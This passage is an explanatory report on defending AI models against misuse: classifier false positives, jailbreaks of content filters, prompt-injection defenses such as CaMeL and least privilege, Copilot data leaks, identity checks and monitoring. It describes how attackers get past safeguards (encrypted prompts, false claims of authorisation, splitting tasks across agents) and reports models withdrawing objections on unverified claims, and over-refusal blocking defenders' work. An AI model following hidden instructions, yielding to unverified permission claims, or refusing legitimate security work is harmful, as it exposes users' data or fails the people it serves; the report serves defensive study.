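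The burden of this protection falls on honest users whose requests score between 40 and 70. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and at launch the classifiers triggered in just under 5% of sessions. If one session in 10,000 were malicious and the classifiers caught every one, attackers would account for about 0.2% of flagged sessions. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, a commentary from the time of the launch, noted that examples of triggered filters were already spreading online and that the filters appeared "quite sensitive".

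Fixing a jailbreak can widen the margin further. Soon after the launch, Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities, which led the US government to restrict the model for some weeks. Anthropic considered this a minor jailbreak that reached only into the margin, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. It still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

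#### Loosening the filters

In biology, the margin originally covered almost the whole subject, so people asking about their lab results often got the weaker model. Anthropic chose this because refining the classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The company then rewrote the constitution with expert advice, described harmless uses in more detail, generated new training data and retrained the classifier (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, August 2026). The number of biology requests sent to a weaker model fell by about 85%.

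Most of the benefit went to patients, students and doctors. Fable 5 still passed requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, so it remained unsuitable for professional biology research. The 85% measures the relief for honest users. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "generally trigger" on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses, but the announcement doesn't include its miss rate, so readers can't tell how much the change weakened security.

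The cybersecurity filters loosened as well. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* promises users of its coding tool about 60% fewer interventions per session. Part of the reduction comes from a rule change that allows Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do. A developer can therefore reduce a filter's false positives by allowing more, without making the filter any better at telling attackers from defenders.

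According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers on the current Fable models also check files, search results and anything else the model reads, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger a block. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for some requests, including those about biology, that the classifiers block before the model answers. This raises the attacker's cost per attempt, but an honest user pays the same charge when a classifier blocks a request by mistake. Anthropic limits the charge to the categories where false positives are rarest, which exclude cybersecurity.

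### Filters against old and new attacks

Many jailbreak studies test a model without the filters a company would put around it. Xin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters*, tested the full pipeline, in which an attack has to get past the input filter, the model and the output filter. They collected 417 harmful requests, paired each with a harmless one on the same topic, and tried ten published attacks on seven older models with six filters.

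The filters stopped most of the attacks. One attack worked on 97% of requests to GPT-4 Turbo without a filter, but five of the six filters caught every attempt. Another worked on 71% of requests to GPT-4o. OpenAI's moderation filter missed 41% of that attack's attempts, LlamaGuard missed 13%, and the reasoning model o3, acting as a filter, missed 2%. These miss rates include attempts that wouldn't have worked on the model anyway, so the share of attempts that got the attacker a harmful answer can't be higher.

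The researchers also tested the filters on the original requests without any jailbreak.

| Filter | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| LlamaGuard | 96% | 6% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |
| PromptGuard | 100% | 100% |

PromptGuard flagged every request, so its success against jailbreaks is meaningless. This also weakens the main finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every attack, since PromptGuard alone would guarantee that result. The results for LlamaGuard and o3 are better evidence. Their false positives included a request for a tutorial on the history of bomb technology. All the harmless requests were on sensitive topics, so false positive rates would be lower on ordinary traffic.

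More accurate filters are also slower and more expensive. Filtering with o3 took about seven seconds and cost about one cent per conversation, whereas LlamaGuard took a few hundredths of a second. A provider could use o3 only on conversations that a cheaper filter flags, similar to Anthropic's cascade.

Xin and colleagues used existing attacks, most of which were not designed to get past a filter, so their results show how well filters stop people who copy published methods. A determined attacker can do much better. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* reported automated universal jailbreaks of both Constitutional Classifiers and the input classifier for GPT-5, with queries costing about $330 and $210 respectively. The attacks took months to develop and ran on accounts exempt from bans. The paper recommended batch-level monitoring in response.

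The query fees are a small part of what such an attack would cost a criminal, who would also have to pay for months of expert work and replace banned accounts. These classifiers mainly raise C, the attacker's one-time cost of developing a method. They do much less to stop someone who obtains a finished method, until the developer discovers it and repairs the filter.

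## How can an AI agent be built so that a hidden instruction does little harm?

The most reliable way to limit the harm is to let ordinary program code, not the language model, decide what an agent may open, change and send. A hidden instruction may still fool the model, but the model can then do only what the code permits. In the attacker's calculation, these limits mainly lower V, the gain from a successful attack.

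Suppose Maya, a bookkeeper at a small firm, asks an email assistant to summarise a supplier's message. The message contains an instruction in invisible type to forward the payroll file to an outside address. To steal the file, the attacker needs the assistant to read the message, treat the hidden text as a request, open the file and send it, so a defender can prevent the theft by blocking any one of these steps.

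Anthropic uses a similar example in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and notes that the attacker doesn't need to choose a victim. The same email can go to a thousand inboxes and reach every agent that summarises it.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

Databases used to have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form that asks for something else, such as a name, and the database runs them. Developers can prevent this with parameterised queries. The program sends the database a fixed command with a blank in it, and the database treats whatever fills the blank as a name, even if it looks like a command.

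A language model has no such blank. As David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a model only predicts the next token from the text so far. Maya's request and the supplier's message reach it as one sequence. Developers can make attacks harder by putting markers around the message or training the model to ignore instructions inside it. But the model still has to interpret the markers, and nothing guarantees that it will follow them.

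David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program with special privileges that an outsider tricks into using them on the outsider's behalf. Programmers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", and prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He recommends reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack, and distrusting any product that promises to stop prompt injection altogether. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may be a poor use for a language model.

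The history of SQL injection is one reason for the warning. Those attacks peaked around 2010, after developers had built many websites without protection, and it took a decade of breaches to establish safer defaults. Companies are now adding language models to most kinds of software, and they understand prompt injection about as well as those developers understood SQL injection.

This argument explains why nobody can guarantee the separation, but not how often a model will fail in practice.

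### Limiting what the assistant can do

Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. Maya's assistant needs access only to the supplier's message to summarise it. Without access to the payroll file, it can't forward the file even if it tries to follow the hidden instruction.

An assistant often holds permissions for everything it might do, because the same product that summarises messages also finds files and sends replies. A stricter design grants permissions for each request and withdraws them afterwards. David C recommends that when a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's, a rule that came out of an online discussion between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the supplier can't open the firm's files, so the assistant can't either while it is working on the supplier's message.

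Least privilege can make an attack less profitable even if it doesn't protect everyone. Take the fraudster whose attack cost $10,000 to develop, works one time in ten and brings in $60 when it works. If the attack spreads by email, each try costs almost nothing, and the fraudster breaks even after about 1,700 targets. If only one assistant in 20 has the permissions the attack needs, the fraudster has to reach about 33,000 targets to break even.

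Some tasks need broad permissions, but a developer can still keep private data, untrusted content and outside communication from coming together in one session. Stealing data through a hidden instruction requires all three, because the instruction arrives in the untrusted content and the private data leaves through outside communication. For example, Maya's assistant could compare the supplier's message with the firm's accounts, as long as it can't send anything outside until she starts a new session. The rule is easy to enforce because nobody has to judge whether a message looks malicious. It protects the secrecy of files better than it protects the files from damage, since an agent with no way to communicate could still follow a hidden instruction to delete them.

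A sandbox is a closed environment in which an agent can run programs without reaching the rest of the computer or, usually, the internet. It matters most for coding agents, which constantly run programs they have just written. If the hidden line got Maya's assistant to write a program that uploads the payroll file, the program couldn't reach the file or the internet. But a sandbox doesn't restrict an email tool that runs outside it, so the assistant could still attach the file to a message if it had permission.

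Finally, the system can ask the user before it does anything risky. Maya, who wanted a summary, would see a request to send the payroll file to an address she doesn't recognise, and refuse. Ordinary code has to write the request and show the real file name and recipient. If the model wrote the request instead, an attacker could make it describe the action as something harmless, such as saving a draft.

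### CaMeL

CaMeL, a design that researchers at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, enforces rules of this kind outside the model. It builds on Willison's "dual-LLM" pattern, which divides the work between two language models. One plans the task and can use tools, but never reads untrusted data. The other reads untrusted data but has no tools, and can only return a value such as a date or a paragraph of text. In CaMeL, the planner writes its plan as a Python program (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026).

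For Maya's request, a simplified plan might be:

```
message = get_latest_email(sender="supplier")
summary = reader("Summarise this message", message)
show_to_user(summary)
```

The planner writes these lines after seeing only Maya's request. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs them in order. The second line passes the message to the quarantined reader, and the hidden instruction may well fool the reader. It might even return "Forward the payroll file" as its summary. But the interpreter stores that answer as text, and the only remaining step is to show it to Maya. No line of the program forwards anything, and the attacker can't add one because the program was complete before the system opened the message.

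#### Labels on data

A fixed plan isn't enough when the task involves sending something. Suppose Maya asks the assistant to send the supplier whichever document the message requests. The plan has to include a step that sends a file, and the file's name has to come from the message. If the hidden line gets the reader to return "payroll", the program will run as planned and send the wrong file.

CaMeL deals with this by tracking the data, a technique called information flow control. Each value carries a label that records where it came from and who may see it. When the program combines two values, the result keeps the restrictions of both. In its simplest form, the rule is

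readers(a and b combined) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

where ∩ means the people who appear on both lists. If Maya and her manager may see the payroll file, and Maya and the supplier may see the message, then only Maya may see a letter that draws on both. Just before each use of a tool, the interpreter compares the label with the recipient. The supplier isn't on the payroll file's list, so the interpreter blocks the email or asks Maya about it. Rewording the contents makes no difference, because the label stays attached to whatever the reader produces from the file.

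*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which studies agents as a problem in programming-language theory, gives examples in which CaMeL's labels miss information that a program reveals by not doing something. If a program sends a reply only when a secret answer is "yes", an outsider who gets no reply can infer that the answer is "no", although no labelled data has been sent. Most systems that use such labels tolerate a leak of one bit (a single yes or no) per run. That is harmless for most secrets, but it means these systems are "provably secure" only under a particular definition of a leak.

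The exceptions are probably the larger risk. Maya's firm has to send salary figures to the tax office, so someone must write a rule that allows it. *The LLMbda Calculus* notes that information-flow systems often relax their guarantees this way to stay usable, and that reviewers should examine these exceptions most closely.

### What CaMeL costs, and how newer designs compare

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, the set of simulated office tasks on which Nasr and colleagues broke Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching. Testers record whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it carried out the injected instruction.

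According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, CaMeL was substantially more secure on AgentDojo than Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching or tool filtering, which switches off the tools that a task doesn't seem to need. It completed somewhat fewer tasks than an unprotected agent, a loss that the paper calls comparatively modest. The gain in security should survive adaptive attacks better than the gains from prompting, because an attacker can keep rewording a hidden instruction until a model obeys it, but rewording can't add a step to a plan that is already finished.

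An agent can fail at a task because the planner writes a faulty program, or because the planner can't write the program until something has read the data. If Maya says "do whatever the supplier asks", the instructions that matter are inside the untrusted message. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* expects such failures to become less common as models get better at planning and writing code. Better models should write fewer faulty programs, but they won't help with requests like Maya's, which ask the assistant to do what the design prevents.

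*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes another design, in which the system checks whether each proposed action fits the user's request. Forwarding a payroll file, for example, clearly doesn't fit a request for a summary. If a language model does the checking, though, an attacker can try to fool that model as well.

Progent instead lets people write rules about actions, such as "send files only to addresses inside the firm". Other systems have a second model write the rules from the user's request. Rules like these are easier to add to an existing agent than CaMeL's split, but they too can reduce the number of tasks the agent completes. In Narisetty and colleagues' test, the agent completed two-fifths fewer tasks under attack with Progent than without it.

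FIDES is the system most similar to CaMeL. Like CaMeL, it combines labels with a separate reader and did well on AgentDojo. *The LLMbda Calculus* criticises both for building the split between two models into the architecture, where developers can't easily change it for other kinds of task. The survey describes a looser form of information flow control, which lets an agent work freely with untrusted data and blocks only certain dangerous actions. Under this approach, Maya's assistant could follow most of the supplier's requests, but not a request to send out the payroll file.

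More recent work, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, considers agents that work together. It describes an attacker who plants an instruction in a database. One agent reads the database and passes the text to a second agent, which handles email. The second agent's planner treats the text as a request from a colleague and sends private information to the attacker. The separation fails because untrusted data is treated as a trusted message once it passes between the agents, so the data has to keep its label there too.

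Two proposals from autumn 2026 extend the access rules. *RATION* (2026) sets an agent's access by a numerical estimate of risk, and *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) applies information flow control to agents that leak private data. A numerical estimate could allow more useful work than a fixed ban, but an attacker might try to keep each step's estimated risk low.

### How often do hidden instructions still work?

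Few firms would accept an agent that can complete fewer tasks if models almost never obeyed hidden instructions. Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 has some of the most detailed figures on how often these attacks work. The table shows the number of scenarios in which an attacker succeeded at least once, and the share of all attempts that succeeded.

| Type of agent | Attempts per scenario | Broken without extra safeguards | Broken with them | Successful attempts, without and with |
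|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10 | 10 of 110 | 0 of 110 | 2.64%, 0% |
| Computer use | 200 | 2 of 14 | 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 0.07% |
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 | 9.26%, 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 | 56.87%, 12.80% |

A browser agent works with web pages, while a computer-use agent operates a whole screen with a mouse and keyboard. For coding and computer use, the extra safeguards are probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it. For browsers, Anthropic also used a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the combination "auto mode", which is now the default in its coding tool, Claude Code.

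The zero in the browser test is less impressive than it looks, because red-teamers developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and did not adapt them to Fable 5.1 or to auto mode. The coding test favoured the attacker much more. The security company Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on the same 40 scenarios it later used in the test, and gave it 200 tries at each. Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of their target, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely.

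Most of the coding failures came from a conflict between safeguards. When Fable 5.1's cybersecurity filter triggered, the older Claude Opus 4.8, which was more vulnerable to attack, answered instead. All of the stronger attacker's successes came through Opus 4.8, and none of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. The filter didn't choose at random which requests Fable 5.1 answered, so those may have contained easier attacks. Still, the filter, which protects the public from misuse of the model, seems to have made the model's users less safe.

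A separate benchmark by Gray Swan and several partners, including the UK AI Security Institute, shows how the risk grows with the number of attempts. It replays 1,804 attacks from public competitions across 37 scenarios involving coding, other tools and computer use. The Claude models tested had no safeguards specific to prompt injection.

| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
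| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

The best model from another company, Gemini 3.7 Flash, reached 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. These figures are sensitive to the choice of attacks. In July, The Decoder reported 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts. By September the figure had more than doubled, after nine scenarios and 670 attacks were added to the reported results and Anthropic changed how it ran the test.

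Which product is safer also depends on the attacker. For Fable 5.1, coding was safer than computer use in the benchmark (0.3% versus 4.1% after 15 attempts), but coding was far more dangerous against Gray Swan's trained attackers.

Computer-use agents seem to have improved. VentureBeat reported in February that an attacker broke through Claude Opus 4.6 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. Safeguards reduced the 200-attempt rate to 57.1%. In September, an attacker with 200 attempts broke through Fable 5.1 in 14% of scenarios.

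OpenAI publishes a different kind of score. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% when the attack was in a direct message and 97.13% when it was in outside content. If these are the shares of attacks that the model resisted, about one hidden instruction in 35 worked. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 25%, but they rarely are, because some scenarios are much easier to break than others.

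Even a low attack success rate can add up across many users. If 0.1% of attempts succeeded, a malicious email that reached a million assistants would fool about 1,000 of them. Anthropic described a 1% rate for browser agents as a "meaningful risk" when Claude Opus 4.5 was its most resistant model. These rates are a strong reason to limit what a fooled assistant can do, particularly in products with millions of users.

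### Leaks in 2026

Researchers found several flaws in commercial assistants this year that stricter design rules would have limited. In August, the security company Varonis disclosed CoSnitch, a chain of flaws that could make Microsoft's Copilot leak sensitive data. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* reports that the attack combined malicious links with false entries in the assistant's long-term memory. Microsoft has patched the flaws. Source labels would have helped if they had stayed on anything the assistant saved. The assistant would then not have treated a note from an untrusted source as the user's own wish in a later conversation.

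The same month, *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) described a way around the safeguards of two other assistants. The malicious instructions stayed encrypted until they had passed the filter at the entrance and were inside a protected part of the system. A rule that restricts what the agent can do doesn't depend on reading the attack. If decrypted text keeps the label of the encrypted text it came from, the system can still refuse to let it trigger risky actions.

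Maya's situation is closest to ReLeak, a set of three flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the edition that works with a company's emails, chats and files. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) explains that the attacker only had to send an email, and the victim didn't have to open it. When the victim later asked Copilot for something ordinary, Copilot retrieved the email along with other material and leaked private data. Microsoft fixed the flaws between September and November, and the researchers know of no real attacks.

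The three flaws let data out through an image address, a link to a saved file, or code, without needing Copilot to send an email. In one case, a documented sandbox block on outgoing traffic failed. Cutting off outside communication once an assistant has read a stranger's message would have limited all three flaws, but the block has to cover every route by which one computer can contact another. It also has to work as documented, which developers can confirm only by testing it.

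Copilot has had this problem before. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw that also required no action from the victim. *SearchLeak Flaw Exposed Sensitive Data in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reported a flaw in June that needed one click. Closing each route after someone finds it stops the known attack, but the assistant still combines private data, untrusted content and ways to send data out.

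### Harm that breaks no rule

A hidden instruction can do damage without stealing anything. The supplier's message might contain an instruction to leave a price rise out of the summary. CaMeL's plan would still run correctly, and the interpreter would show Maya the summary because she is allowed to see it. The label would record that the summary came from an outside message, but not whether the summary was accurate.

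David C gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling a recruitment system to approve it. Least privilege and sandboxing don't help here, because the system can do this with only the permissions it needs to score CVs. The harm falls on the other applicants. An employer could have a person check the highest-scoring CVs, which would catch some of these cases but use up some of the time the system saved.

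Confirmation fails when users approve everything, and frequent requests encourage them to. Suppose Maya's assistant asks her to approve 40 actions a day, or about 10,000 in a working year, and one of them comes from an attack. Approving without reading would be right 9,999 times. If the assistant asked only before sending a file to a new outside address, and 1 in 100 of those actions did that, she would see about 100 requests a year and might read them. Anthropic's auto mode interrupts users less often by having a classifier make many of these decisions. The classifier doesn't get tired, but an attacker can try to fool it.

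If an assistant refuses a quarter of its legitimate tasks, the firm using it may also undo the protection by granting it wider permissions or switching to a less restricted product. Developers can avoid some of this lost usefulness by matching the rules to the task. An assistant that only summarises messages loses almost nothing if it follows a fixed plan and has no way to send files. One that answers customers by itself needs to act on what strangers write, so a limit on the size of refunds may be more useful than any attempt to stop customers' messages from influencing its plan.

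## Do identity checks, usage limits and monitoring stop attackers?

Identity checks, usage limits and monitoring stop some attackers and slow others down, but closing an account does little to an attacker who can easily replace it. These defences matter most when the attacker is the user. Limits on an agent's permissions protect its user from a stranger's hidden instruction, but they don't help when the user asks for malware. The provider then has to decide whom to serve, how much each customer may do and when to cut someone off.

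### Tiered access

In a tiered release, a developer gives different customers different levels of access. Anthropic sells Claude Fable to everyone, with strict filters on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI's trusted access programme for cybersecurity relaxes some safeguards for users who verify their identity.

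Access tiers help when a request's wording doesn't reveal its purpose. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests to Fable 5 into four categories. The filters are meant to block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, and allow benign ones, such as installing security updates. Low-risk dual use includes finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find, and the filters block some of it as a safety margin. High-risk dual use includes breaking into a system to test its defences. Security professionals and criminals both do this every day, so whether it is legitimate depends on who is doing it and whether they have authorisation. Fable 5 therefore blocks this category "until we have better controls to limit access to known good actors".

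Blocking AI help with security work hurts defenders. Cisco Talos, the technology company's security research group, calls this the "safety penalty". In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, was dealing with a breach when its main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data. Vetted access is meant to prevent such refusals by giving approved users help that other users don't get.

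### Can an attacker rebuild a restricted tool?

Vetting achieves little if the people it turns away can get the same ability elsewhere. Whether they can is an open question in biology, where some developers of AI tools for designing molecules and proteins publish a paper but withhold the program. Carter and Butchello (2026) propose tiers of access to such tools in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. They argue that managed access keeps out some malicious users and makes it possible to oversee the others' use.

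*ReproBAIT* (Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, tested whether coding agents could rebuild such tools from a description. The researchers gave four agents training data, 12 hours on one graphics chip and either a paper's abstract or its full text, with no internet access. Each agent had to build and train a tool that did the same job as the original.

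The agents tried to rebuild three tools. One was an unnamed, closed commercial program for designing molecules. Another, ProteinMPNN, suggests a protein sequence to fit a given shape. RFdiffusion3, the most complex, generates protein structures, and the researchers tested only its simplest function. The table gives each rebuilt tool's score as a percentage of the original's, averaged over three attempts with the full paper.

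| Agent | Closed molecule tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6% (copied known structures) |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3.8 (open-weight) | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

An attempt cost an average of $13 for the closed tool, $19 for ProteinMPNN and $31 for RFdiffusion3. By comparison, dozens of academics worked on rebuilding AlphaFold2, a program that predicts protein structures.

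No agent clearly reproduced RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored well by looking up known proteins instead of generating new ones. Claude Opus 5 reached 60% in its best attempt, but almost none of its designs contained a beta sheet, a structure that appeared in 98 of the original tool's 100 designs. The original training code also scored 0% when the researchers ran it for the same 12 hours, so the agents may have needed more time. Their failure therefore doesn't mean that complex tools are safe from copying.

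The success with the closed tool is also less alarming than it looks, because the score measured only the share of outputs that were chemically valid molecules, not whether those molecules would do anything useful. The agents optimised for that score, while the original developers had no reason to. ProteinMPNN was a harder test, but its code is public and the agents may have remembered it. A judge model found signs that they had in 17 of 24 attempts.

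Publishing less would probably not help much, because the average ProteinMPNN score was 84.5% with only the abstract and 92.2% with the full paper. The training data may matter more. The researchers supplied it, so their results don't apply to a tool whose data an attacker can't get. The researchers suggest more study of data controls as a safeguard.

AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) concludes that reverse engineering may undermine efforts to prevent misuse of closed tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) raises a similar concern about rules that mainly restrict individual tools or datasets. Another AISI study, from October, found that removing dangerous data from a model's training worked for open-weight protein models, but that further training might undo the effect.

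Righetti, Lukosiute and Black, in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, therefore favour trusted access with identity checks. If an agent can rebuild a tool, it makes sense to check who uses the agent as well as who uses the tool. Claude Fable 5 refused to take part in Muthupandiyan and colleagues' test, so one developer already restricts this kind of work. But two of the four agents that matched the closed tool have downloadable parameters, and no provider can check who runs them.

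### Identity checks and the grey market

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) draws on research by Zilan Qian for the newsletter ChinaTalk to describe how customers get access anyway. Providers block Chinese internet addresses and may require a foreign phone number, a credit card and a live biometric check. A chain of intermediaries offers a way past each obstacle. Some forge identity documents, and if that fails, agents travel to low-income countries and recruit people to pass the check in person.

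The checks cost these intermediaries money, but many customers share the expense. For example, if recruiting someone cost $100 and 50 customers shared the resulting account, each would pay $2. Someone planning an attack can use this market, which mostly serves harmless people such as students, programmers and hobbyists.

Uren reports that access through this market can cost 70% to 90% less than the official price. Sellers collect free credits for new accounts, split one subscription among several people and sell records of their customers' conversations. Some also charge for a leading model but supply a cheaper one, so the discount on genuine access is smaller than it seems. Still, the regional ban and identity checks have evidently not made access expensive for people who know where to buy it.

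Other attackers steal accounts. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that Cisco found some hackers apparently using compromised company accounts instead of paying for their own. An identity check at sign-up does not stop them, because the real customer passed it. Vetting also makes an account more attractive to steal, because the thief gets its extra permissions. A provider can catch this only by asking for proof of identity again or noticing that the account's behaviour has changed.

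### What a closed account costs the attacker

A rate limit caps how many requests an account can make in a given time. Suppose developing an attack takes 500,000 requests and each account may send 1,000 a day. The work would take 500 days with one account but only one day with 500, so an attacker can shorten the wait by paying for more accounts.

Bans work in a similar way. Suppose developing a jailbreak triggers 100,000 flags from the provider's filters, and the provider closes an account after 50. The attacker needs

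100,000 ÷ 50 = 2,000 accounts

At $5 each, they cost $10,000, which would double the initial cost for the fraudster whose method already cost $10,000 to develop. The table shows how the cost changes with other assumptions.

| Situation | Accounts needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ban after 50 flags, $5 per account | 2,000 | $10,000 |
| Ban after 10 flags | 10,000 | $50,000 |
| Identity checks raise the price of an account to $50 | 2,000 | $100,000 |
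| Provider links accounts in groups of ten and allows 50 flags per group | 20,000 | $100,000 |
| Identity checks and linking together | 20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Identity checks and linking, but a better method triggers only 1,000 flags | 200 | $10,000 |

Identity checks and account linking reinforce each other because the checks raise the price of each account and linking raises the number of accounts an attacker needs. Providers can link accounts that share a payment card, an internet address or unusual timing. An attacker can avoid this by buying a separate card and connection for each account, but that also raises the price per account.

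The last row shows why bans are much less effective against skilled attacks than against brute force. Bans add little to the cost of an attack that rarely triggers a filter or that somebody else has already developed. They also don't affect the work an attacker does on a downloaded model.

Providers that banned accounts after only a few flags would ban honest customers too. If filters wrongly flag 0.05% of a customer's requests, the customer reaches 50 flags after about 100,000 requests. A chemist whose requests are wrongly flagged 1% of the time reaches 50 after 5,000, which an automated program can send in a day. Providers can reduce the problem by counting only recent flags, comparing customers with others in the same field and having a person review the account before closing it.

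### Monitoring before and after the answer

Live blocking stops a request or answer while the customer waits, so the check has to be fast and use little compute. Later review can use slower models and human investigators, and can consider everything the customer did afterwards. By then the answer can't be taken back, but the provider can still close the account and repair the filter.

Anthropic relied on monitoring and later review for Fable 5. In its June 2026 *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company described monitoring as a way "to quickly detect and shut down any successful attacks" that got past the filters. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days for this review. The company said this hurt its dealings with customers, as well as reducing their privacy.

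Batch-level monitoring looks for patterns across many requests or accounts, to catch attackers who divide a forbidden task into pieces that look harmless. Cisco Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit that ran break-ins with more than a dozen specialised agents. No agent had the whole plan, so no single request looked like an attack, and Talos found little or no sign that the models objected. A provider that grouped the requests by target might have noticed that one customer was collecting a company's staff names, studying its login system and asking about its backups.

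Repetition is another clue, especially against automated attacks like the one AISI ran on Anthropic's and OpenAI's filters in February.

### What developers' threat reports reveal

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The cases range from fake dating apps to state espionage, and in several the attackers had done serious harm before the company intervened.

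One group, which Anthropic links to Russian intelligence, targeted more than 20 organisations and took over 300,000 identity records from a North African government agency. Suspected affiliates of the criminal group ShinyHunters took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. They also stole a company's API key (a code that lets a program use the model) and used it for roughly three weeks. In that time they broke into a French retail chain and kept attacking an earlier victim.

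Three weeks is a long time compared with these attacks, one of which went from a single stolen login token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Monitoring that takes days can prevent later attacks, but it is too slow to stop one this fast.

Closing an attacker's account also doesn't stop others from using the same method. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-backed campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, the company had found the same method in use among every class of attacker it investigated, including lone individuals. Anyone can now download software that reproduces much of this method.

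The report can't show how often monitoring succeeds, because it covers only operations that Anthropic found and stopped. The company also chose the most notable and novel cases, and says they aren't typical. The three-week figure comes from one stolen key, and the usual delay may be much longer or shorter.

It is also unclear why Anthropic found almost no misuse of its strongest models. Apart from one case of copying, none of the operations used Fable or a Mythos-class model. Strict filters and vetting may have kept attackers away. But Fable 5 was available for only about two of the nine months, because it first went on sale in June and was then unavailable for some weeks. Some attackers may also have used it without Anthropic noticing.

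### What attackers' own logs reveal

Cisco Talos studied a different group of attackers, who had accidentally exposed logs from their AI coding tools online. These tools record the user's prompts on the computer where they run. Talos collected logs from users of Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini.

The attackers rarely needed a sophisticated jailbreak. Most claimed to have permission, for example by saying they owned the target or were competing in a hacking contest. When one man was running a bulk-mail operation, the model clearly objected that his recipients had never signed up. He replied that they were former users of his site, and the model withdrew the objection without requiring evidence.

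Some models asked for proof of authorisation or refused to run an exploit against a live website. But one attacker switched to a model without safeguards after meeting refusals. Another was building a tool to knock websites offline, and the model began to object only after delivering a working version.

Attackers' skill still mattered. Novices could build malicious tools but struggled to improve or repair them, while experts used AI to find new vulnerabilities on a large scale. A French-speaking operator with modest programming skills fell between these extremes. The operator had a target list of 9,180 servers and collected data from 54 of them. That is a success rate of only 0.6%, but automation made each attempt so easy that the operator could tolerate the failures.

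These findings strongly support vetted access. A model in a conversation has no good way to check a claim of permission, but a provider can check it before the conversation starts. Search engines, for example, make people prove they control a website by placing a code on it. A provider could require the same before its model tests a site for weaknesses.

The logs are poor evidence of how often safeguards work, though. They come from people careless enough to expose them, and those people may also be less skilled at jailbreaking than other attackers. Someone who gave up after a refusal would leave little for Talos to find. The logs record the model's replies but not what the provider did later, so the provider may have closed some of these accounts. Talos also couldn't always tell criminals from legitimate security researchers.

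Neither source shows how many attackers nobody detected, but comparing the two could give an estimate. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and checking what share of the next catch is marked. Suppose researchers recover the logs of 50 attackers, and the provider had already caught 20 of them. This would suggest that the provider catches about 40% of such attackers. If it had caught 1,000 attackers in all, the estimated total would be about 2,500. The true total would probably be higher, because attackers who leave their logs online are likely to be easier to catch.

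### Copying a model through its answers

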